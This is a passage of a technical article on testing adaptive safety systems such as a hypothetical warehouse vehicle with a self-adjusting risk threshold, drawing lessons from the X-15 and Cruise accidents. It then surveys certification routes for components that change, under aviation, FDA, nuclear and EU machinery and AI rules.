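Suppose the update rule sets the warehouse vehicle's threshold to 0.001 after every near miss and then raises it by 0.0004 an hour until it reaches 0.005. The vehicle approaches a blind corner, and the estimator gives a 0.003 probability of contact. If the last near miss was an hour ago, the threshold is 0.0014 and the vehicle slows down. If the last ten hours passed without a near miss, the threshold is 0.005 and the vehicle drives on at 2 m/s. The scene is the same in both cases, so a test that specifies only the scene has no single correct result.

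The test input therefore has to be a starting state followed by a timed sequence of events. *Model Driven Mutation Applied to Adaptative Systems Testing* (2012) similarly defines a test case as a "context flow", a sequence of situations that the system encounters.

Testers cannot try every sequence of events that the system might adapt to. If each hour can be quiet or contain a near miss, a camera fault or a failure of the ceiling sensors, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible ten-hour sequences. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a review of the field, says that self-adaptive systems are hard to test partly because there are so many contexts and settings, and partly because conditions can arise that nobody foresaw. It found few applications of automated testing to such systems.

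Testers can load the few values that the vehicle retains from its past instead of simulating ten hours of driving. These values are the threshold, its lowest value in the last hour, the time left in a crawl and the near misses awaiting review. This list may be incomplete. For example, if a camera adjusts its brightness slowly, earlier light levels also affect its current image. To check the list, testers can bring the vehicle to the same stored values through two different histories and then present the same scene. If the responses differ, the vehicle retains something that is not on the list.

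### Covering the adaptation logic

The warehouse vehicle has four modes: normal driving, crawling after a high estimate, standing still because of the guard, and the fallback. In each mode, its threshold can be rising, steady or falling. Testers have to cover all twelve combinations, because four runs could include every mode and every threshold movement but still miss the rise during a crawl that let the vehicle speed up three seconds early. They also have to attempt the forbidden transitions, such as leaving the fallback without a supervisor.

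Coverage can be low even when the tests are thorough. *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* (2020) describes a procedure that chooses new simulations to reach more of a formal specification. For one example system, 390 simulations in 57 seconds covered less than 40% of the specification's transitions, because the system implemented only some of the behaviour that the specification allowed. For another, 133 simulations in 18 seconds were enough for full coverage. Testers have to establish whether each uncovered transition is impossible or just untested.

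High coverage can also mislead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's accuracy, the diversity of its test inputs and the coverage of its neural network provide only limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. Coverage of the adaptation logic is more relevant, but a test run can pass through a transition and still end in the wrong response.

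Testing in stages helps engineers find errors early and locate them more easily. *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (2018) begins with one-way tests of the steps in the feedback loop, then closes the loop, and finally tests the system online. The scheme leaves out changes that occur while the loop is running, which happen all the time on a vehicle. If the loop takes 0.4 s from reading the sensors to applying a new setting, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 0.8 m in that time. A near miss during those 0.4 s may lower a threshold that the loop has already read. Testers should therefore introduce changes between every two consecutive steps of the loop.

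### Faults, drift and restarts

These histories make a reasonable minimum for the warehouse vehicle:

| History | What must hold | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The camera freezes for two hours on a busy shift | The threshold does not rise | The rule treats missing data as quiet hours |
| Dust lowers the detection rate from 99% to 79%, one percentage point an hour | An alarm sounds well before the end | The alarm compares only neighbouring hours |
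| Twenty pickers arrive within a minute after ten quiet hours | The vehicle slows and stops as specified, and the first near miss lowers the threshold | The rule waits for an hourly average |
| Eleven hours pass without a near miss | The threshold stays at or below 0.005 | The upper limit is missing |
| The power fails while the threshold is 0.001 | The threshold is at most 0.0015 an hour later | The software restarts with a default of 0.002 |

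Gradual drift is easy to miss because no single hour looks unusual. The drift alarm in Lanotte's gate compares only the two most recent periods, so it may not go off however far the detection rate eventually falls. A second alarm that compares each hour with pre-release results would detect the decline.

A restart can disable the safeguard along with the function it protects. If the threshold jumps from 0.001 to 0.002, the monitor should report a violation, because the rise exceeds 0.0005. But if the restart has erased its record of the last hour, the monitor has nothing to compare the new value with. A restart might also cancel the fallback, and staff would soon learn to restart the vehicle because that is quicker than fetching a supervisor. Testers should cut the power at every stage of an adaptation, including the moment between storing a new threshold and logging it.

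Some faults are deliberate. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) analyses a drone that receives its instructions over Wi-Fi. An attacker could flood its software with messages so that it processes instructions too late, and the drone could fly into somebody. Tests for a warehouse vehicle that depends on ceiling sensors should include late, lost and false messages.

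### Deciding what counts as correct

A program can check every run against the three formulas in the specification, but the formulas allow many thresholds. After a complicated history, nobody knows whether the threshold should be 0.0026 or 0.0031. Adaptive systems often lack a complete test oracle, which is a way to tell right results from wrong ones.

AdapTA, the method proposed in *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* (2025), can change its test cases, its testing strategy and its oracle, the function that computes the expected result. In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2019) argue that every step of testing has to become self-adaptive, because the system's behaviour might otherwise escape the tests. They propose a pool of test cases that evolves alongside the system.

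The case for adapting tests along with the system is convincing for scenarios, because tests of the old corners lose most of their value when the racks move. But adapting the oracle, which determines whether a test passes, is dangerous. If the threshold creeps up to 0.005 and the expected value rises with it, every test passes. The safety formulas and the method for counting contacts should stay fixed, and only people should be able to change them.

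Metamorphic relations avoid the need to know the right answer. They state how the results of two related tests must compare. For the warehouse update rule, useful relations include:

- Worse visibility must never relax the threshold.
- An additional near miss must never lead to a higher threshold.
- A restart must never lead to a higher threshold than uninterrupted operation.
- Moving the whole history to another day must not change the result.

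Suppose near misses occur in hours 3, 6 and 9. In clear air the camera records all three, and the threshold at hour 10 is 0.0014. In dust the camera records only the first, so the threshold climbs to 0.0038 by hour 10. Comparing the two results reveals the error without anyone having to work out the ideal threshold for a dusty day.

The visibility relation can also raise a false alarm when the simulated vehicle is free to react. In dust, the vehicle may slow down and avoid the near miss it had in hour 9 in clear air. If it records only the near miss in hour 6, its threshold in hour 10 is 0.0026 instead of 0.0014, even though the system is working correctly. Testers should therefore apply the relation to the update rule alone, using the same near misses in both runs and changing only the visibility.

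An update rule that always left the threshold at 0.005 would satisfy all four relations, so the suite also needs tests that fail unless the threshold changes, such as by falling to 0.001 after a near miss.

### Planting faults in the update rule

Engineers can check how good their tests are by planting faults in copies of the software and counting how many the tests detect. This method is called mutation testing, and each altered copy is a mutant.

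| Planted fault | History that reveals it | Check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold rises by 0.004 an hour instead of 0.0004 | 8 quiet minutes | Adaptation formula |
| The upper limit of 0.005 is missing | More than 10 quiet hours | Adaptation formula |
| The rule ignores the camera's self-check | Quiet hours with a frozen camera | Requirement that the threshold must not rise |
| The limiter uses the threshold from an hour ago instead of the lowest since then | A near miss, then a proposal to return at once to the old threshold | Adaptation formula |
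| The threshold rises by 0.0003 an hour instead of 0.0004 | One quiet hour | Only a comparison with the original program |

Random histories rarely reveal the missing limit, because the fault appears only when there are no near misses. If every hour has an even chance of containing a near miss, the chance that an 11-hour history contains none is 1 in 2,048. A suite of 100 such histories would fail to reveal the fault 95% of the time. Histories written by testers can miss it too, because testers tend to fill them with events.

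Tests of the complete vehicle cannot reveal the fault in the limiter, because the present update rule never proposes a sudden rise. The fault becomes dangerous when somebody replaces that rule with a learned model. Testers therefore also have to feed proposals directly to the limiter.

In *Model Driven Mutation Applied to Adaptative Systems Testing*, a test detects a mutant if the mutant chooses a different configuration from the original program. By this criterion, the slower rise in the last row counts as a detected mutant, even though it is harmless. The criterion also relies on the original program being correct. A report should therefore state separately how many mutants the safety checks detect without comparing them to the original.

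### Searching for failures

Most randomly generated runs end without an incident, so adaptive stress testing searches for runs that end in one. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as when a picker steps out, how noisy the scanner is and how late a near-miss report arrives. A run earns a large bonus if it ends in contact with a person. Otherwise, it loses more points the farther away the nearest person stayed. Every run also loses more points the less probable its disturbances are. A learning algorithm uses these scores to choose the disturbances for the next run.

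The penalty for a disturbance is the negative logarithm of its probability, so penalties add when probabilities multiply. Suppose one kind of collision requires a picker to sprint out of an aisle (probability 0.001) while the scanner drops out (0.01). It has a combined probability of 0.00001 and a penalty of 11.5. Another kind requires five mildly unusual events, each with a probability of 0.2. It has a combined probability of 0.00032 and a penalty of 8.0. The search favours the second kind, which is 32 times as likely and harder for a tester to imagine. Without the penalty, the search would keep finding collisions in which pickers throw themselves in front of the vehicle.

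For an adaptive system, the search should also cover the hours before the collision. At ten decisions a second, a ten-hour history contains 360,000 decisions, too many to search efficiently, so testers can split the search in two. A coarse search over hourly events finds dangerous starting states, such as a threshold of 0.005 combined with a dirty lens. A detailed search then covers the 600 decisions in the last minute before the corner.

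A search may miss the scenarios where the system fails, so finding no failures does not establish that the probability of failure is low. If the search finds a collision, the probability of that one path is only part of the total probability of failure.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Suppose the true probability of contact in a run is 1 in 100,000. Ten million ordinary runs would produce about 100 contacts, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the estimated probability would be within 10% of the truth about two times in three. Testers would need about 38 million runs to get that close 19 times in 20.

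Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more frequent and corrects for this afterwards. In the example of the sprinting picker, let a contact occur exactly when the sprint and the scanner dropout coincide. The testers raise both probabilities to 0.5, so a quarter of all runs end in contact. Each contact then counts as

(0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004

instead of 1. The estimate is 0.25 × 0.00004 = 0.00001, which is correct, and about 300 runs give the same 10% standard error as ten million ordinary ones. Real examples gain less, because nobody knows so exactly what causes the contacts.

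Suppose a contact can also happen by a second route, after a long quiet period and without a sprint or a dropout, with a probability of 0.00002. The true total is then 0.00003. The chance of seeing this route at least once in 300 weighted runs is about 0.15%. The testers would almost certainly report 0.00001, a third of the true value, with an error of 10%, and their data would show no sign of the mistake.

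If the second route did turn up once, the estimate would jump to about 0.013, more than 400 times the true value. The testers have made runs without a sprint or dropout about four times rarer than they really are, so this contact would count as 3.96. Testers can prevent such jumps by using the real probabilities in half the runs, since no run can then count as more than 2. They would still need a search, or far more runs, to find the second route.

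Long histories make the weights less stable. If testers raise the chance of a near miss from 10% to 50% in each of ten hours, the weight of an entirely quiet history is 1.8¹⁰, or 357, while most other histories have very small weights. For an outcome that near misses do not affect, 141 of these runs give about as much information as one ordinary run. Testers should therefore change the probabilities at only a few moments, which the search can help identify.

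### Choosing a threshold and reporting the results

Zheng and colleagues want testing to supply the runtime safety layer with known failure modes and calibrated thresholds. Suppose the warehouse engineers use dummies to stage 1,000 dangerous encounters on a test floor. At a threshold of 0.001, the vehicle fails to slow in time in 10 of them and slows needlessly in 12% of harmless encounters. At 0.002, it fails in 20 and slows needlessly in 5%, and at 0.005, it fails in 60 and slows needlessly in 1.5%.

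If the site's safety criterion allows at most 3% missed hazards, a threshold of 0.002 passes, with an observed rate of 2% and an upper limit of 2.9% at 95% confidence. A threshold of 0.001 would more than double the needless slowdowns, and 0.005 clearly fails. Choosing 0.002 as the starting value would not be enough, because the update rule may choose any value in the permitted range. The engineers have to lower the top of the range or attach conditions to the higher values. If they compare many candidates, they should confirm the chosen one with new encounters, as they would for a revised requirement.

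| Measure | On the warehouse vehicle | How a report can understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Dangerous encounters in which the vehicle does not slow in time | By counting only people the vehicle's sensors detected |
| False alarms | Needless slowdowns per hour | By averaging busy shifts with empty nights |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of a fault to the first response | By leaving out faults the vehicle never detected |
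| Time to recover | Time until the speed and the threshold return to normal | By measuring only the speed, when the threshold can take ten hours |
| Harm caused by the response | Fallen loads, collisions from behind and injuries during or after the slowdown | By ending each run at the first contact |

The engineers should give the worst results as well as the averages, and separate them by the threshold in force.

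### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft. Three were built, and only the third had the self-adjusting MH-96 flight control system. On 15 November 1967, this aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

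The MH-96 adjusted its gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move to correct a given error. The gain has to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain makes the control loop unstable in dense air. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that a component called the gain changer kept the gain as high as possible by measuring oscillations at one frequency. It raised the gain when the oscillations were weak and lowered it when they grew too strong.

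Other signals could distort that measurement in two ways, and both happened on the last flight. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's movements contain some of the same frequency, so they could push the gain too low. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics, hide the oscillation and let the gain rise too high.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, begins its timeline one minute after launch, when an experimental probe's motor started arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for 2 minutes and 46 seconds. The electrical noise repeatedly lowered the adaptive control system's gain. Above the atmosphere, small rockets steered the aircraft. The system armed them automatically when the average gain reached 90% and disarmed them when it fell to 60%, levels the engineers had chosen from flight experience. The rockets were therefore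 unavailable for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and the pilot, Adams, had no indicator showing this.

Adams switched to manual control of the rockets but apparently misread a display and turned the aircraft sideways. It entered a spin at an altitude of about 73 km. During the spin, large commands and rapid rotation kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation, and the gain rose to its maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 km, but as it descended into denser air, its tail surfaces swung back and forth at their top speed of 26° per second. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke up at about 18 km.

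The engineers could have tested for the first part of this sequence by simulating flight above the atmosphere with several minutes of electrical noise at the gain changer's frequency. They came close to doing this. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that they connected the electronics to a full-size ground simulator and found that a sharp command from the pilot could lower the gain enough to disengage the rockets. They then filtered out much of the effect of the pilot's commands and made the switching logic tolerate dips in the gain. A test with longer-lasting noise would probably have shown that these changes were insufficient. Barshi and colleagues also blame the failure to test the experimental equipment before installing it.

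A simulation that started in a spin with the gain at its maximum and continued into denser air could have exposed the violent oscillation at the end. There were reasons to try this. Barshi and colleagues list the tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a known problem, and NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

In NASA's simulator study, researchers varied two of the aircraft's stability properties until it was unflyable without assistance, but its handling with the MH-96 remained acceptable. This supported the claim that the system could adapt to a different aircraft. In the accident, however, the initial problem was false signals to the gain changer, not the aircraft's properties. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the circumstances that led to the behaviour, using a detailed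 model of the original controller and a six-degree-of-freedom simulation of the aircraft's motion.

Thompson and Welsh conclude that the system worked as designed, so mutation testing would not have helped much. They attribute the loss to several factors but do not excuse the adaptive feature, because it was supposed to work under practical conditions. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the lack of warnings, and think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. A full test would therefore have included the pilot, the displays and the ground controllers.

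### The Cruise collision of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car, which hit her and later dragged her about 6 m. This account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which the driverless car's operator, Cruise (2024), filed with California's utilities regulator. The report mainly concerns what Cruise told the authorities. Koopman (2024) uses a separate, redacted 86-page analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent to explain the technical causes.

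The Cruise robotaxi correctly stopped after hitting the woman, but then classified the accident as a side impact and pulled over with her trapped underneath (Fortune, 2024). Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked her before another car hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the robotaxi then failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of it had hit her and was wrong about its own position.

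Pulling over after a side impact can be sensible because it clears the lane, but here too the right response depended on what had happened just before. A stationary car with nobody in view may move off, but not if it was tracking a pedestrian just before an impact and she then vanished from its sensors. A simulation could have exposed the fault if it continued after the first contact, removed the pedestrian from the sensor data and gave the car a wrong point of impact. Testers could have checked the car's response without deciding how it should classify the collision, by using a metamorphic relation which states that if a nearby pedestrian disappears from view at the moment of impact, the car must not move further than it would if she were still visible.

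The warehouse vehicle's specification has a similar fault. Suppose a collision breaks the camera and leaves a person lying below the height the guard's scanner covers. The risk estimate is now missing, so the vehicle falls back to crawling at 0.3 m/s and could drag the person 6 m in 20 s. The designer has to add a different fallback for any suspected contact, in which the vehicle stops and stays still until somebody has checked around and underneath it.

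## Obtaining approval for a component that will change

Suppose the manufacturer notices the fault in the crawl fallback only after selling a hundred warehouse vehicles. The repair may take a day, but the manufacturer may need a new approval before installing it, because the assessor approved the earlier software. The same problem arises whenever the update rule moves the threshold, and hourly changes are too frequent for the manufacturer to seek approval for each one.

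### Why change breaks ordinary certification

Ordinary certification covers a fixed configuration of hardware, software and settings. Engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. If the configuration changes, some of those test results no longer apply to the product in use.

RTCA and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, issued DO-178C for airborne software in December 2011. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from the programming-tool maker AdaCore, describes it as the primary document that authorities such as the FAA in the United States and EASA in Europe use to approve such software.

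Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, explain that adaptive software conflicts with civil aviation certification, which assumes that developers can completely specify a system's correct behaviour and verify it before operation. Rushby (2006), in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, notes that DO-178B, the previous edition of the avionics software standard, required proof that software performs "all and only the specified behaviors". Adaptive systems leave some behaviour to be learned or tuned in flight, so he proposed an alternative way of showing compliance.

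The warehouse vehicle avoids part of the problem because its response requirement refers to the threshold in force. If the requirement specified 0.002, the vehicle would violate it as soon as the update rule raised the threshold to 0.003. Under the actual requirement, an update rule that follows a short fixed formula is ordinary software with a complete specification.

Even with a good requirement, the assessor needs evidence that every threshold the rule can choose is acceptable. A learned model also has no complete specification, so it can pass every test for the written requirements and still respond to something nobody thought of, such as the colour of a picker's jacket.

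Aircraft designers have mostly avoided these gaps by fixing the choices in advance. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) reports that commercial aircraft had partially adopted adaptive control through gain scheduling, in which the controller picks its settings from a prepared table according to the flight condition. He blamed the certification process for the fact that controllers that learn in flight had not reached commercial use after five decades of research. A later FAA study, with research by NASA and the manufacturer Honeywell, still found limited use of adaptive software in aviation.

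Developers and regulators have three ways around the problem:

| | Freeze the component | Approve a plan of changes | Approve a method and its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority approves | One version | The present version, a list of future changes and the tests for them | A calculation, its inputs and the limits on its result |
| What the developer must show | This version is safe | The present version is safe, and the tests would stop an unsafe change | The calculation is sound, and the limits contain its errors |
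| Who checks each change | The authority | The manufacturer | The operator or the software, by following the method |
| What triggers a new approval | Any significant change | A change outside the plan, or a departure from its tests | A change to the method or limits beyond what the approval allows |

### Freezing each version

Under the first approach, the component may learn in the laboratory but not in use. The manufacturer collects data from operation, trains a new version, tests it and applies for approval. Between approvals, every vehicle runs the same software.

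The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. It excludes learning in operation. Drafts of ARP6983/ED-324, the machine-learning standard that SAE and EUROCAE have been developing together, have had the same limit. Work on both documents has continued, so an applicant should check the scope of the edition in force.

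Engineers can sometimes change numbers in a system while its code stays frozen. DO-178C calls settings stored separately from the code "parameter data items". Engineers can verify that the code handles every permitted set of values, and then verify each new set without repeating all the tests of the code. A manufacturer of warehouse vehicles working to a similar standard could change a threshold from 0.002 to 0.001 with relatively little work, but somebody would still have to verify the new value before the vehicle used it. This approach therefore suits a threshold that engineers revise every few months, but it doesn't readily work for one that changes every hour.

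### Approving a plan of changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices obtain approval for some changes before making them. Congress gave this practice a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the law on medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain, and the FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts:

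1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control those risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Afterwards, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new application if it follows the protocol. According to FDA slides on section 515C, the device must be safe and effective without any of the changes, so the manufacturer cannot use the plan to get an unfinished product approved. If the manufacturer cannot resolve faults in the plan, the FDA may approve the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

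One hypothetical example in the guidance involves something like a risk threshold. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, stays within a set margin of the original version's.

The comparison with the original version guards against bio-creep. If the margin were 2 percentage points and the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous one, five updates could lower the sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Similarly, a competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to this one must by law compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. The competitor can use a changed version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that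 version in a later application.

The guidance also describes changes that a plan does not cover. In the same example, retraining unexpectedly enables the software to predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no tests for predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new approval to claim this improvement. In another example, the plan allows retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer needs a new application because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the product or an injunction.

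The guidance covers updates that software installs by itself. The FDA acknowledges that these updates add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for them, which for the warehouse vehicle would be the permitted range. The plan should also state how often updates are expected and whether all devices change together or each adapts to its own site. If they adapt separately, as a hundred vehicles with a hundred thresholds would, the plan should name the local conditions that justify a change. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version.

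### A device that changed under its plan

Fibresolve, a program by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1's result with that of a second model, which also considers age, sex and a measurement of lung capacity. If any of these data are missing, the program uses version 1.

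The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

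The protocol required the team to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more on either measure. Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. They also include zero, so the data do not establish that version 2 is better.

The 10-point margin is generous. Version 1 identified 41% of patients with the disease, so a loss of 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it had found. With enough patients in the test, a version that was really 5 points worse would probably pass. The FDA may reasonably accept this for a diagnostic aid that doctors use alongside other evidence. But if a vehicle misses 2% of dangerous encounters, the same margin would allow a new version to miss almost 12%, so a designer who uses this method for vehicles needs a smaller margin.

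The team also tested version 2 on the patients it had used to validate version 1. None of them were in the training data, and using the same patients makes the comparison more precise. But with each new version, the developers learn more about what works on these 300 patients, so passing the test becomes weaker evidence that a version will work on others. Some members of the team work for IMVARIA, which is normal under such a plan. The manufacturer does the testing, so the quality of the protocol matters more than it would if the FDA examined each result before release.

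Fibresolve does not learn while doctors use it. Its update shows that a manufacturer can replace one frozen version with another under a plan, but gives little evidence of how the FDA would treat a device that retrains itself overnight.

### Changes determined beforehand in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against its requirements, before a provider sells a high-risk AI system. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

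*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) compares this exception with the FDA's plans and notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. Because Article 43(4) covers changes in performance as well as changes to the system, "the threshold may vary between 0.001 and 0.005" would be a poor description. The provider should also submit the update rule, the tests, and the rates of missed hazards and needless slowdowns measured at both ends of the range, so that the assessor knows how the range would affect people before approving it.

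### Approving the method and computing the value in operation

The US nuclear regulator has approved a form of dynamic risk management for nuclear plants. A plant's licence specifies how long safety equipment, such as an emergency pump, may be out of service. If the operator cannot restore it within this "completion time", often 72 hours, the plant usually has to shut down. The time is fixed, whether everything else is working or a second pump is also under repair.

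A 2006 draft by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's association, describes replacing the fixed time with a flexible one calculated from the plant's risk. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), approved the resulting guidance, NEI 06-09-A, on 17 May 2007, according to *License Amendment Request for Adoption of TSTF-505, Revision 1*, a model application for plants that want to use the guidance. The NRC treats the guidance as the method for evaluating and extending completion times. An operator needs a licence amendment before using the method, but it does not apply again for each calculated time.

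The estimator is a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that calculates the rate of core damage (significant melting of the fuel) from the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and people. Software that the industry calls a risk monitor recalculates the rate for the equipment currently available. Apostolakis notes in *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee*, a record from the NRC's advisory committee, that the proposal relied on these models and on risk monitors. In the terms used for the warehouse vehicle, they are risk estimators.

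EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026), from the electricity industry's research institute, gives the basic formula:

added probability of core damage = added rate × time

Each period out of service is allowed an added probability of at most 1 in 100,000. The permitted time is this limit divided by the added rate, up to a maximum of 30 days.

| Added rate of core damage | Calculated time | Permitted time |
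|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 365 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 36.5 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 3.65 days | 3.65 days |

A second budget, ten times smaller, applies to large early releases of radioactivity, and the operator has to use the shorter of the two times. Under the guidance, operators also may not deliberately enter a state with a total core damage rate of 1 in 1,000 a year or more, so the last row would matter only after an unplanned failure.

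If the plant's condition changes, the operator has to recalculate. Suppose a pump has been out of service for 10 days at an added rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, which has used 27% of the budget of 1 in 100,000. Then a generator fails, and the added rate rises to 1 in 1,000 a year. The remaining 73% of the budget will last another 2.65 days. Without recalculating, the operator would think 20 days were left.

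The ceiling protects against some errors in the model. Suppose the model gives an added rate of 1 in a million a year, and the true rate is 100 times higher. The calculated time is ten years, but the ceiling limits it to 30 days, over which the added probability is only 0.8 in 100,000, still within the budget. The ceiling alone keeps the plant within the budget as long as the true added rate is below about 1.2 in 10,000 a year. The ceiling gives less protection when the equipment matters more. If the model gives 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the plant may run for 30 days and use about eight times the budget.

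Core damage has occurred too rarely to calibrate the model against it, so reviewers have to examine the model's parts instead. These include pump failure rates, which engineers can measure, and the list of ways failures can combine. The approval therefore depends on the same assumption about shared causes of failure that can halve the warehouse vehicle's estimated risk.

The method can also give a permitted time when nobody should use it, such as when all the redundant sets of a required system are out of service at once and the plant has lost the function completely. By late 2016, the NRC had raised concerns about model text it had already approved for licence amendments, and most of these concerns related to such cases. Designers who use this approach should therefore list the states in which the calculation does not apply, as well as limit its result. The programme has continued to change.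 The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* (2024), a letter from the plant owners' joint group, records that the NRC issued its final safety evaluation of a revised version on 18 December 2023.

The warehouse operator could use the same calculation when a ceiling sensor fails at a blind corner. Suppose the failure adds 1 contact per 100,000 hours of use, and the authority accepts an added probability of 1 in 10,000 for each failure. Vehicles may keep using the corner for 10 hours, but a maximum of one shift reduces this to 8. If dirty lenses triple the added rate, the limit falls to 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the guard's own scanner has failed, the calculation does not apply and the vehicle stops.

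The budget covers each failure separately, so ten sensor failures a month could add ten times the accepted probability. An operator also has to track the total. Nuclear plant staff have hours or days to question a surprising result, whereas the vehicle acts on a new estimate within a second. The approach therefore transfers best to slow decisions, such as how long to tolerate a fault or how far to raise a threshold this week.

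### Machines that change themselves under EU law

The warehouse vehicle is a machine, so in Europe its manufacturer has to follow the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. The regulation has a category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. To assess such a component, the manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The same requirement applies when such a system is built into a machine.

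The regulation's safety requirements work much like approval of a method and its limits. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The risk assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the ways the machine's behaviour is intended to change. The machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

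The range from 0.001 to 0.005 and the evidence for it therefore belong in the vehicle's risk assessment before the first sale. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, so threshold changes within the assessed range should not require a new assessment.

Because the category depends on machine learning, a threshold that a short fixed formula adjusts would apparently fall outside it, even if the formula can make the vehicle dangerous. A learned component that can only slow the vehicle might fall inside. The general safety requirements apply to both, and a manufacturer would be unwise to assume that a formula needs less scrutiny just because outside assessment is not compulsory.

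Until this summer, a machine with a learned safety component was subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the regulation moves machinery to the part of the AI Act for products regulated mainly under their own sector's law, and quotes its reasoning that applying both laws together might lead to overlaps. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will become part of the Machinery Regulation. The exception in Article 43(4) therefore remains relevant to AI in medical devices, but a vehicle manufacturer should plan around the machinery rules.

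The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, gives the reason: the duties were about to apply before the relevant standards were ready. These are the dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, according to its corrected 2023 text |
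| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for systems that affect fundamental rights |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

### Permissive plans and frozen faults

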